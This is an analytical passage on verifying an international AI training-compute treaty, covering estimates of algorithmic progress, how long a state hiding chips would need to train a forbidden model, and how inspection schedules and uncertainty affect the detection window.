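Estimates that use newer models and broader tests are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. They estimated how much extra computation improves capability when methods stay the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold per year. But they estimated the effect of extra computation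 from just 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama, and the yearly fall ranges from four- or fivefold using either of the first two generations to twentyfold using Llama 3.1.

### The sixtyfold estimate and its critics

The highest prominent estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty. It measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less computation. Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he fitted a line over time to the training FLOP of the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 57-fold fall in required computation per year, which he rounds to 60, while the median gives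 a 16-fold fall.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports a high figure. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it using 7.8×10^23 FLOP instead of 8.6×10^24. If that pace continued for a year, the computation needed would fall nearly fiftyfold.

Under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result because their developers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got 44-fold and 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections are harder to answer. The slopes for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold per year, so a few models can greatly change the average. Newer developers may have tuned their models to the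 benchmarks. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, which uses extra computation that the method doesn't count.

The estimated contribution of algorithms also depends on which score is chosen as the threshold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that in earlier work on image recognition, an easy threshold made algorithms look unimportant, while a hard one made them seem to explain almost all of the gain. The Rosetta Stone paper tried a method much like Scher's in an appendix and got estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Ho and colleagues considered that result unreliable.

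Scher's overall estimate is twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold, and he does not rely on the sixtyfold figure. His critic disagreed with him less than the title suggests, agreeing that threefold is too low for catch-up progress and forecasting a fall of about 13-fold for one capability level in the year to September 2026.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in computation | Range |
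|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | about 3-fold | varies by benchmark |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1–50 across model families |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, one researcher's judgement | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, the author's overall judgement | 20-fold | 2–200 (80%) |

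Other reviews differ in which of these estimates they accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, gives half the weight to the cost of running models, and arrives at 2.5-fold, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5.

### Which rate applies to a cheater

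A cheater who wants to match an existing model can train on its outputs and copy its methods, so the catch-up rate applies. But a treaty against superintelligence is meant to stop a capability that no model has yet, so the cheater would have no such model to copy. Epoch AI notes that training on a larger model's outputs reduces the computation needed for an existing capability but doesn't give access to a higher one. For a new capability, three- to tenfold therefore seems a more reasonable range than twenty- or sixtyfold.

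Even threefold could be too fast for a cheater with a fixed stock of chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In its experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3×10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from developers using a few good ideas at ever larger scale. Tadepalli calculates from the same study that improvements independent of scale total only 2.6-fold over 2012–2023, or about 9% a year.

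That low figure calls for caution because the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, it extrapolates to 10^23, and it did not test improvements in data or post-training. Progress may also come in rare jumps, since the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. A verifier could see the FLOP requirement fall slowly for years and then lose most of the window to one discovery.

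### How fast the window shrinks

If the chips and their speed stay the same, a run that would take T days today takes T / r^t days if it starts t years later, where r is the factor by which the required computation falls each year. An experienced team with 10,000 H100s now needs 162.5 days for 5×10^25 FLOP. The table shows what happens to that run if the response takes 30 days.

| Yearly fall | Training time for a run that starts in a year | Window | Time until no window is left |
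|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162.5 days | 132.5 days | never |
| 3-fold | 54.2 days | 24.2 days | 18 months |
| 10-fold | 16.3 days | none | 9 months |
| 20-fold | 8.1 days | none | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 2.7 days | none | 5 months |

If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the training time shrinks to a third after one year. The window would also shrink to a third if the response were instant, but with a 30-day response it shrinks to less than a fifth. An estimate of the window therefore needs a date as well as a utilization figure. Replacing the experienced team's 356 trillion FLOP/s with the best-case 768 trillion shortens the run by a factor of 2.2. Algorithmic progress shortens it by the same factor in about eight months at threefold a year, and in four months at tenfold.

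Growth in the cheater's computing capacity would shorten the window further. In Gan's model of a pause, such growth more than halves a rival's catch-up time over two years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the training time would fall to a ninth over the same period.

A treaty can try to slow this progress by restricting research that would make training more efficient, as MIRI's draft does. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments would probably need such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Without them, he writes, negotiators would have to keep lowering the legal limit on training computation, and such limits would stop working if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either cover more and more chips or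 cover a large share from the start.

Research is harder to police than chips. Barnett suggests tracking and interviewing the fairly small number of people who can advance the field, but a state might refuse to let inspectors into a classified programme. Controls on people would also be much less effective if AI systems did the research. Tadepalli models AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and finds that progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this figure is not a probability, but the result means that a verifier cannot count on a constant yearly rate of progress even if the chip stock never grows.

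### Costs and shortcuts

Estimates of training computation usually cover only the final, successful run. A cheater also needs computation for experiments and failed attempts. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, which forces developers to test them in expensive runs. If experiments and failures took as much computation as the final run, the experienced team's 162.5 days would become 325.

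Generating training data with another model takes additional computation, although the price of that computation is falling fast. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds that the price of reaching a given score on a standard set of benchmarks falls by a median of 73-fold per year. MIRI's draft also lets people keep using existing models, so a cheater might generate the data openly on declared chips and save the hidden ones for training.

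A cheater could need less computation by starting from a published model that anyone can download. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5×10^24. If the computation used in earlier and later training can simply be added together, continuing to train gpt-oss-120b would save at most 10% of a 5×10^25 FLOP run, or at most half of a 10^25 FLOP run. The actual saving depends on whether the published model is a useful base for the forbidden one.

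Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, can save far more computation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the computation. Distillation requires a capable teacher, so it would help most after somebody else had built a dangerous model.

A cheater can also train a weaker model and let it think for longer. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training computation tenfold requires about 25 times as much computation each time the model is used. His token counts for one science benchmark, 1.6 million against 111,300, give a factor closer to 14. Extra thinking eventually stops improving the answers, and models with more training did better at every thinking budget. Still, a tenfold saving would cut the 162.5-day run to 16 days, and the cheater might accept a model that needs much more computation to use.

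These additions and shortcuts do not predictably cancel out. Experiments could plausibly double or triple the computation needed, while a good teacher model could cut it by a factor of thirty. An analyst should therefore state which additions and shortcuts a FLOP requirement includes, and especially whether it assumes the cheater starts from scratch.

### Why MIRI set its thresholds so low

MIRI's draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit restricts how far anyone can improve an existing model. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the training limit is probably less than a hundredth of the computation they used.

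Governments would ideally restrict dangerous capabilities directly, but developers can measure a model's capabilities only after training it, which may be too late. They can, however, estimate its training FLOP in advance. MIRI argues for such a low limit because "nobody knows" how high a limit would be too high. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also argues that current models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities, such as automating AI research.

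Algorithmic progress gives MIRI another reason for a low limit, because one that looks extremely strict when proposed could be quite permissive by the time it takes effect. MIRI expects a treaty to take effect one or two years after its November 2025 proposal. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much after two years as 9×10^24 FLOP did at the start. If they become twenty times as efficient each year, it would achieve as much as 4×10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 FLOP mark that the largest runs have only recently passed.

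MIRI acknowledges that a higher limit would be easier to police, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000, but it gives this little weight. It also admits that its thresholds are a gamble, because they assume that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. Inspectors would probably allow only pre-treaty algorithms in monitored runs, but they could not enforce that rule on hidden chips.

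The main objection is that the limit forbids a great deal of harmless work. It would be illegal to train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, and MIRI says that even frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense when it made the proposal. Existing laws are far more lenient. The European Union's AI Act applies its systemic risk rules from 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 defines frontier models from 10^26, but neither law bans training above those levels. MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would waste a huge amount of value. To reduce the loss, it would let people keep using existing models and allow exceptions for work such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

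The fog argument supports caution, but it supports a limit of 10^23 or 10^22 just as well as 10^24, because the dangerous level could be lower still. The choice of limit also depends on how much its supporters value the forbidden work, which MIRI does not estimate. MIRI's strongest argument for a wide margin is algorithmic progress, because there is evidence that it will shrink the margin.

### Utilization has a ceiling, but the requirement has no known floor

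Utilization cannot exceed 100% of the chips' peak speed in the number format the cheater uses, and availability cannot exceed 100% of calendar time. If a verifier assumes both maximums, no cheater with those chips can work faster than assumed. This makes the estimated window too short, but by a limited and known amount, because full peak for 16-bit training is about twice the best-case speed and 2.8 times that of an experienced team.

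Past progress shows that the FLOP requirement can fall a long way, and nobody has found a comparable floor for it. If 10^22 FLOP were enough for a dangerous model, an experienced team with 10,000 H100s could train it in 47 minutes, and no inspection system could respond in time. A verifier can therefore calculate the shortest possible training time only after choosing a capability target, and has to defend that choice by judgement.

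## Combining the ranges into a range for the detection window

After a verifier has chosen a capability target, the training time still depends on inputs that nobody knows exactly. An analyst can enter a range for each input into the training-time formula to get a range of training times and see which input accounts for most of its width. Using only the most likely value of each input, or the value most favourable to the cheater, gives a single training time and doesn't show how likely a faster run is.

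The cheater in this example has 10,000 hidden H100s, trains in 16 bits, and needs about 5×10^25 FLOP. Documented runs support a utilization between 20% and 50% of the 16-bit peak and an availability between 80% and 97%. The example also assumes that the FLOP requirement could be anywhere from a third of the central estimate to three times that estimate. The factor of three is only illustrative, and it is modest given how little anyone knows about the capability target. Each of the three ranges is a 90% range, meaning the analyst sees a 5% chance that the true value lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above.

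### How the uncertainties add up

The formula multiplies and divides its inputs, so taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

ln T = ln C − ln N − ln P − ln U − ln A

On a logarithmic scale, three times the central value and one third of it are equally far from the centre, at a distance of ln 3 = 1.099. The centre of each range is its geometric mean, which for utilization is √(0.20 × 0.50) = 31.6%.

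The variance (squared standard deviation) of a sum or difference of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. JCGM (2008), the standard guide to measurement uncertainty, notes that taking logarithms makes this rule exact for products. It also explains that dividing the half-width of a 90% range by 1.64 gives the standard deviation. All three inputs here have 90% ranges, so the 1.64 cancels out and the analyst can add the squared half-widths directly.

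| Input | 90% range | Centre | Half-width in logarithms | Half-width squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP requirement (C) | 1.7×10^25 to 1.5×10^26 | 5×10^25 | 1.099 | 1.207 | 85% |
| Utilization (U) | 20% to 50% | 31.6% | 0.458 | 0.210 | 15% |
| Availability (A) | 80% to 97% | 88.1% | 0.096 | 0.009 | under 1% |

The squares add up to 1.426. The square root of that is 1.194, and e^1.194 is about 3.3. At full peak the run would take 58.5 days, so at the central values it takes 58.5 / (0.316 × 0.881) = 210 days. The 90% range is 64 to 693 days, a factor of 3.3 each way.

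This calculation assumes that each input is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. QuantEcon's *Fault Tree Uncertainties* explains that the product of independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal. A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median. In this example, the mean training time is 273 days, but half of the possible runs finish within 210 days. Reporting only the mean would make the verifier's position look better than it is.

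The variance shares imply that better information about the FLOP requirement would narrow the range most. If the verifier learned the requirement exactly, the range would narrow from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 1.6. Learning the cheater's utilization exactly would narrow it only to a factor of 3.0, and better data on availability would make almost no difference.

Utilization still matters for the central estimate. Fixing it at 50% and keeping the other two ranges would lower the middle training time from 210 days to 133 and the fast end of the 90% range from 64 days to 44.

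### All the best cases at once

Suppose the analyst sets every input to the end of its range that favours the cheater: a FLOP requirement of a third of 5×10^25, utilization of 50% and availability of 97%. The run then takes 40 days. Each input had a 5% chance of being even more favourable to the cheater, but the distribution above gives only a 1.1% chance that the run takes 40 days or less.

The three inputs are independent, so the chance that all of them are at or beyond their best-case ends is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. A 40-day run is much more likely than that because one very favourable input can make up for ordinary values of the others. For example, with central values for utilization and availability, the cheater would finish in 40 days if the forbidden model needed only 9.6×10^24 FLOP.

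Risk analysts have studied this problem in environmental regulation. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, assessments meant to protect health typically use a single high-end value for each input. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) explains that when an analyst multiplies several such values, the result lies at a higher percentile than any of the inputs. How much higher depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each one is and which percentile the analyst chose.

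If the inputs are lognormal, independent and equally uncertain, setting two of them at their 1-in-20 values gives a 1-in-100 result. Three give about 1 in 460, and four give about 1 in 2,000. The training-time example has three inputs but is closer to the two-input case, because the FLOP requirement is much more uncertain than the other inputs.

*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two ways to measure the effect. The first is the ratio between the stacked result and the true result at the intended percentile. Here the stacked training time is 40 days and the true 1-in-20 time is 64, so the stacked estimate is too short by a factor of 1.6. The second is the percentile at which the stacked result falls, which here is 1.1 instead of 5. Cullen found that the effect was large in some published risk assessments and small in others, so an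 analyst has to calculate it for each case.

### Why a skilled cheater makes the extremes less rare

These probabilities assume that the inputs are independent, but they probably aren't, because a team's engineering skill affects several of them. Good engineers write faster code, restart failed runs sooner and know more ways to train a model with less computation. Two of the best-documented runs fit this pattern, since Meta's had higher utilization and availability than Reflection's.

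JCGM's rule for perfectly correlated inputs is to add the half-widths directly instead of adding their squares. The total would then be 1.099 + 0.458 + 0.096 = 1.653, a factor of 5.2 in each direction, and the 90% range would run from 40 to 1,097 days. The stacked best case would be no rarer than the best case on any one input, because a cheater at the 1-in-20 level on one input would be at that level on all of them.

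Partial correlation gives results in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of inputs, the range widens to a factor of 4.2 and a 40-day run has a chance of about 1 in 34. A perfect correlation between utilization and availability alone would raise the factor only from 3.3 to 3.4. The width of the range depends more on whether teams that use their chips well also need less computation.

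The two advantages may sometimes conflict, because a cheater who chooses a mixture-of-experts design needs fewer FLOP but gets worse utilization. If this trade-off produced a correlation of −0.5 between the advantages, the range would shrink to a factor of 2.6 and a 40-day run would become a 1-in-430 event.

No published data show how strongly utilization, availability and the efficiency of methods correlate overall, because developers rarely report all three for the same run. General skill seems likely to matter more than the choice of design, because DeepSeek combined a compute-efficient mixture-of-experts model with a utilization not far below Meta's. If so, the stacked best case is somewhat more likely than 1 in 90, though assuming perfect correlation would be extreme.

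### What the response time does to the spread

A fixed response time takes up a much larger share of a short run than of a long one, so subtracting it increases the ratio between them. A 162.5-day run is 2.8 times as long as a 58.5-day run. Subtracting a 30-day response leaves detection windows of 132.5 and 28.5 days, and the longer window is more than 4.6 times the shorter.

The same effect magnifies small errors in training time. A small percentage change in the training time T changes the window by T / (T − R) times that percentage, where R is the response time. This multiplier is 1.2 for the 162.5-day run, 2.1 for the 58.5-day run and about 4 for the stacked 40-day run. If the cheater in the 58.5-day case raised utilization by a tenth, the run would end about five days sooner, which would shorten the window by almost a fifth.

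Across the whole distribution, subtracting a 30-day response from training times of 64 to 693 days leaves detection windows of 34 to 663 days. The top of the range is now 20 times the bottom, up from 11 times. The chance that there is no window is 0.4% with a 30-day response, 4% with 60 days and 12% with 90. A government that shortened its response from 90 days to 30 would remove nearly all of that risk without learning anything new about the cheater.

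The response time is also uncertain, but the analyst can't include it in the logarithmic sum because the formula subtracts it. If a response could take from 15 to 60 days, the 58.5-day run would leave a window of 43.5 days at best and none at worst. The 162.5-day run would leave between 102.5 and 147.5 days.

Whether these windows are long enough depends on the inspection schedule. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study of nuclear facilities for the European Commission, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) show that the answer also depends on assumptions such as whether the inspected party can observe the visits, whether detection has a deadline and how often inspectors miss a violation. The table applies the first assumption to the two runs. It assumes that the response takes 30 days and that inspectors visit the hidden site on every round and always recognise the chips.

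| Inspection schedule | Chance of stopping the 58.5-day run | Chance of stopping the 162.5-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days, start of the run unrelated to the visits | 95% | 100% |
| Every 90 days, start unrelated to the visits | 32% | 100% |
| Every 30 days, cheater starts just after a visit | 0% | 100% |
| Every 90 days, cheater starts just after a visit | 0% | 100% |
| Random dates, 30 days apart on average | 61% | 99% |
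| Random dates, 90 days apart on average | 27% | 77% |

Visits every 30 days would stop the fast run 95% of the time if the cheater starts on an arbitrary day. But a cheater who knows the schedule can start right after a visit and finish a day and a half before the next one. To stop this cheater every time, inspectors would need 13 evenly spaced visits a year for the fast run, but only three for the slow run.

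If visits happen on random dates, a cheater gains no advantage by waiting until just after one to start, because the date of the last visit doesn't help predict the next. But random dates work less well than a regular schedule against a cheater who ignores the visits, since long gaps sometimes occur by chance.

If inspectors overlooked the chips on half of their visits, and the slow run's start were unrelated to the inspection schedule, a 90-day cycle would stop the run only 62% of the time and a 30-day cycle 95%. Avenhaus and Krieger describe the trade-off between making more visits and making each visit more reliable. With random inspection dates, missing violations on half of the visits has exactly the same effect as making half as many visits.

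Only about 4% of runs in the full distribution are faster than the 58.5-day run. If the cheater always starts just after a visit, visits every 30 days are in time for 96% of runs, and visits every 90 days for 78%. The 30-day schedule can therefore look useless or nearly sufficient, depending on whether the analyst reports one fast run or the whole range.

### A fixed limit, 8-bit training and an uncertain stock

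The variance shares change greatly if the treaty's legal limit, rather than an uncertain capability target, defines the cheater's success. If that limit is exactly 5×10^25 FLOP, the middle training time is still 210 days, but the 90% range narrows to 132–336 days. Utilization then accounts for 96% of the variance and availability for 4%, so a verifier has good reason to study how efficiently the suspected state trains its models.

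Another uncertain factor is how much faster the cheater trains with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, which depends heavily on the model. *TorchAO* (Or, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for low-precision models, reports that 8-bit training was up to 1.5 times as fast for a dense model with 405 billion parameters on 512 H100s, and up to 1.43 times as fast for one with 70 billion on 1,920 H200s. A model with 8 billion parameters trained only 10–25% faster, because converting numbers between formats takes time and only large matrix multiplications save enough time to make up for that.

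Mixture-of-experts models gain less from 8-bit training. In tests on DeepSeek-V3's design, *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) reports gains of 6–16% over 16-bit training, with larger gains when the experts were spread over more chips. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports a 15% improvement in utilization for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters. A cheater therefore can't easily combine the best 8-bit speedup with the savings of a mixture-of-experts design.

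Lower precision could raise the FLOP requirement by making each training step less effective, but 8-bit training seems to avoid this. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) describes training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using a simulated version of Blackwell's 8-bit format. The model's error on held-out text stayed within 0.5% of the 16-bit version's throughout training. On Blackwell chips, this format has twice the throughput of 16-bit arithmetic, so it could at most double the speed of a whole run.

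A reasonable 90% range for the 8-bit speedup on H100s is 1.0 to 1.6. The lower end covers a cheater who gains nothing, and the upper end is slightly above the best measured result. Including this factor reduces the median training time from 210 days to 166. It accounts for only 4% of the variance when the FLOP requirement is uncertain, but 20% when the requirement is a fixed limit.

The number format's share of the variance would grow with newer chips. On GB200s, the fastest 4-bit method in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* processed text 2.0 times as fast as 16-bit training, while a method built into Nvidia's software was about 1.5 times as fast. H100s have no 4-bit arithmetic, but the speedup for a hidden stock of Blackwell chips could plausibly range from 1 to 2. The number format would then account for 35% of the variance under a fixed limit.

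The size of the hidden stock is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, or a factor of about 2.3 each way. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. If a verifier's estimate of 10,000 hidden chips were equally uncertain, stock size would account for 34% of the variance in training time, more than twice utilization's share in the main example.

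The table shows the results of all these variations. Its last two columns show how fast a run would be with every uncertain input at its best case, and the chance of a run at least that fast.

| Case | Training time in days, middle (90% range) | Window in days after a 30-day response | All best cases, training days | Chance of a run that fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 210 (64–693) | 180 (34–663) | 40 | 1 in 90 |
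| Inputs perfectly correlated | 210 (40–1,097) | 180 (10–1,067) | 40 | 1 in 20 |
| 8-bit training added | 166 (49–561) | 136 (19–531) | 25 | 1 in 190 |
| Chip stock uncertain by a factor of 2.3 | 210 (48–912) | 180 (18–882) | 17 | 1 in 400 |
| FLOP requirement uncertain by a factor of 10 | 210 (20–2,202) | 180 (none–2,172) | 12 | 1 in 45 |
| Fixed limit of 5×10^25 FLOP | 210 (132–336) | 180 (102–306) | 121 | 1 in 40 |
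| Fixed limit, 8-bit training added | 166 (98–280) | 136 (68–250) | 75 | 1 in 150 |

The factor-of-10 case may reflect current knowledge better than the factor-of-three case, because a good teacher model alone could cut the computation by a factor of 30. In the factor-of-10 case, the FLOP requirement accounts for 96% of the variance, and the chance of having no detection window rises from 0.4% to 9%.

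### Where the lognormal assumption fails

The lognormal curve has no upper limit, so it gives availability a 1.5% chance of exceeding 100%, which is impossible. The error matters little because availability contributes little to the result.

The curve also does not show the gap between experienced and new teams. The central utilization of 31.6% falls between the two groups, and almost no real run matches it. If the verifier knows which kind of team it faces, it should use a separate distribution for each. With the FLOP requirement still uncertain by a factor of three, an experienced team at 40% utilization and 90% availability would take 54 to 488 days. A new team at 20% utilization and 80% availability would take 122 to 1,097 days.

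The choice of distribution matters most for the extremes. JCGM suggests a flat distribution when an analyst knows only the limits of a quantity. If the logarithm of each input had a flat distribution within its range, the 1-in-20 training time would be 69 days, close to the 64 days from the lognormal distribution. But no run could then take less than 40 days, whereas the lognormal distribution gives a 1-in-90 chance of a run that takes 40 days or less. Nobody has enough data on large training runs to tell which distribution is right about the extremes, so the 1-in-20 figure is much more reliable than the 1-in-100 figure.

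At the slow end, the distribution includes runs that no sensible cheater would start. Epoch AI puts the longest run worth starting at about nine months if hardware and algorithms keep improving at their historical rates. In the main example, 36% of the distribution is longer than that. Excluding those runs lowers the median training time from 210 days to 150 and the fast end of the range from 64 days to 55. Parshall's limit of 740 days may be a better fit for a treaty that slows progress, and it would exclude only 4% of the distribution.

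Assuming independence can also make a range too narrow when an analyst splits one input into parts. Epoch AI faced this problem when it divided its smuggling estimate for 2025 into three periods. Independent random draws for each period would have partly cancelled out, so it added a random factor that all three shared. The same problem would arise if an analyst estimated the FLOP needed for pre-training, post-training and failed experiments separately and added them as if they were unrelated, because a new training method could reduce all three at once.

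None of these ranges covers mistakes, which JCGM excludes from measures of uncertainty. An analyst who confused the 16-bit and 8-bit peaks could halve every training time in the main example, and the 90% range would look just as precise.

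## How analysts have chosen and presented their assumptions

Two of the best-known proposals for policing AI training, one by Shavit and one by Scher and colleagues, each calculate their results from a single chip speed, although combining ranges takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Other analysts give a range for a different quantity, such as the number of hidden chips or the longest training run worth starting.

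### Full use of every chip

Shavit's scheme covers chips that the verifier knows about. Software built into each chip saves a snapshot of part of the model at random times, and inspectors later examine a random sample of chips for snapshots from a forbidden run. A cheater with faster chips needs fewer of them, so the sample is less likely to include one.

The number of inspections follows in three steps, written here with the symbols of the training-time formula:

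N = C / (T × P × U × A)

q = (N / S) × (1 − e^(−f × m))

K = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

- N is the number of chips the run needs if it lasts for time T.
- S is the number of chips the party owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day, and m is the length of a monitoring period in days.
- q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip gives the run away. The chip must have taken part and must have saved at least one snapshot.
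- K is the number of inspections, spread over the length of the run, that gives inspectors a chance p of finding at least one such chip.

Shavit's assumption of perfect chip use sets both U and A to 100%. He gives no measured figures for comparison.

One row of his table covers a projected model with 280 billion parameters that takes 9.9×10^24 FLOP to train. He rounds the H100's 16-bit peak to 10^15 FLOP/s, and at that speed the run needs 314 H100s for a year. If the party owns 100,000 H100s, 0.314% of them take part. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so 95% of the participating chips have saved at least one after a 30-day monitoring period, and q is 0.298%. Inspectors then need 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching the run.

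At 40% utilization, the same run needs 785 chips. The chance q rises to 0.746%, and the number of inspections falls by a factor of 2.5, from 771 to 308. If inspectors planned for 40% utilization and the cheater somehow used every chip fully, 308 inspections would have only a 60% chance of catching the run. If they planned for full utilization and the cheater reached 40%, 771 inspections would have a 99.7% chance.

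Shavit also estimates the staff for a worldwide system. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this requires 232 inspectors, compared with 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. At 40% utilization, 93 would be enough, so his more cautious speed assumption adds about 140 inspectors.

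Shavit assumes that a cheater trains at the full 16-bit peak, which would require 771 inspections. A cheater who trained at the full 8-bit peak would need about half as many chips, and inspectors would have to carry out 1,527 inspections. But the fastest speed that documented runs can support is 768 trillion FLOP/s per H100, which would require only 592 inspections. Shavit's assumption therefore covers a realistic 8-bit cheater.

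Shavit's guarantee is less cautious about the size of the run. A snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped in time, so Shavit promises to catch only runs that reach twice the limit. This allowance cancels most of the safety margin gained by assuming 100% utilization instead of 40%. To catch runs that just reach the limit, inspectors have to search for runs half as large, which raises the number of inspections from 771 to 1,543.

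Shavit gives his formula and inputs, so a reader can recompute every entry in the table. The caption mistakenly gives the training time as 30 days, but the published numbers follow only if the run lasts a year and the monitoring period is 30 days. A 30-day run would give about 758 inspections instead of 771. The difference is small because a longer run uses fewer chips but gives inspectors more opportunities to sample each one.

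### 8-bit training at 50% utilization

Scher and colleagues base their exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100s on 8-bit training and 50% utilization, but they cite no particular training run to support these assumptions.

On an H100, that speed equals the full 16-bit peak. Other speeds give very different times to reach the draft's monitoring threshold (10^22 FLOP) and its prohibition (10^24):

| Assumed speed of 16 H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
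|---|---|---|
| Full 8-bit peak | 3.7 days | 1.0 year |
| 50% of 8-bit peak, as in the draft | 7.3 days | 2.0 years |
| 40% of 8-bit peak, 97% availability | 9.4 days | 2.6 years |
| 35% of 16-bit peak | 20.9 days | 5.7 years |
| 20% of 16-bit peak, 80% availability | 46 days | 12.5 years |

A cluster this small has some advantages over a large one, since failures are rare and the best small clusters reach about 51% of the 16-bit peak. But it suits small models, for which 8-bit training on H100s brings a gain of only 10–25%. Even with a 25% gain, the cluster would reach at most 64% of the 16-bit peak, so reaching 10^24 FLOP would take at least 3.1 years.

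The draft's conclusion holds at every realistic speed in the table, and assuming a slower cheater only strengthens it. The draft aims to let small clusters reach the lower threshold but make it "somewhat impractical" for them to reach the upper one.

The two-year figure fits newer chips better than it fits H100s. The limit applies to H100-equivalents, so an owner could use fewer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips with the same total rating. The fastest 4-bit method tested on Blackwell trained twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. If the owner's 16-bit utilization were 50%, doubling the speed would match the full 16-bit peak, and training would take two years.

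Scher and colleagues use the same 50% utilization to estimate the cost of training models of different sizes on rented B200s. If developers got only 20% of the 8-bit peak, as experienced teams typically do, the same run would cost 2.5 times as much. The 50% assumption, which favours the cheater, therefore also makes lawful training look cheaper than it typically is.

In an online discussion of the proposal, a reader argued that the 16-chip limit was too strict. The reader assumed that the largest current runs use 5×10^26 FLOP and that a cheater would reach 50% of the H100's 16-bit peak. At that speed, 16 chips would need 1,981 years to complete such a run. The reader suggested a limit of about 64 H100s, which would still need about 50 years if better algorithms cut the required computation tenfold.

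A co-author of the draft replied that it was "probably better to use FP8", since developers now train in 8 bits, and that most of the disagreement came from the choice of FLOP target. Switching to the 8-bit peak only halves the 1,981 years, to about 990, while lowering the target from 5×10^26 FLOP to the draft's 10^24 divides them by 500. With the lower target, the reader's 16-bit assumption gives about four years.

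### Counting chips instead of FLOP

A treaty can avoid choosing a speed by defining large-scale training as using thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors can count chips and days directly, and tracking chips through the supply chain may be easier than finding secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart similarly describe a site by its 5,000 H100s and 6 megawatts of power.

The verifier's estimate of what those chips could have trained also depends on the assumed speed. In 90 days, 5,000 H100s would complete about 6×10^24 FLOP with a new team, 1.4×10^25 with an experienced one and 3×10^25 at the best-case 8-bit speed. Whether they could have crossed a limit of 10^25 FLOP therefore depends on the team's experience.

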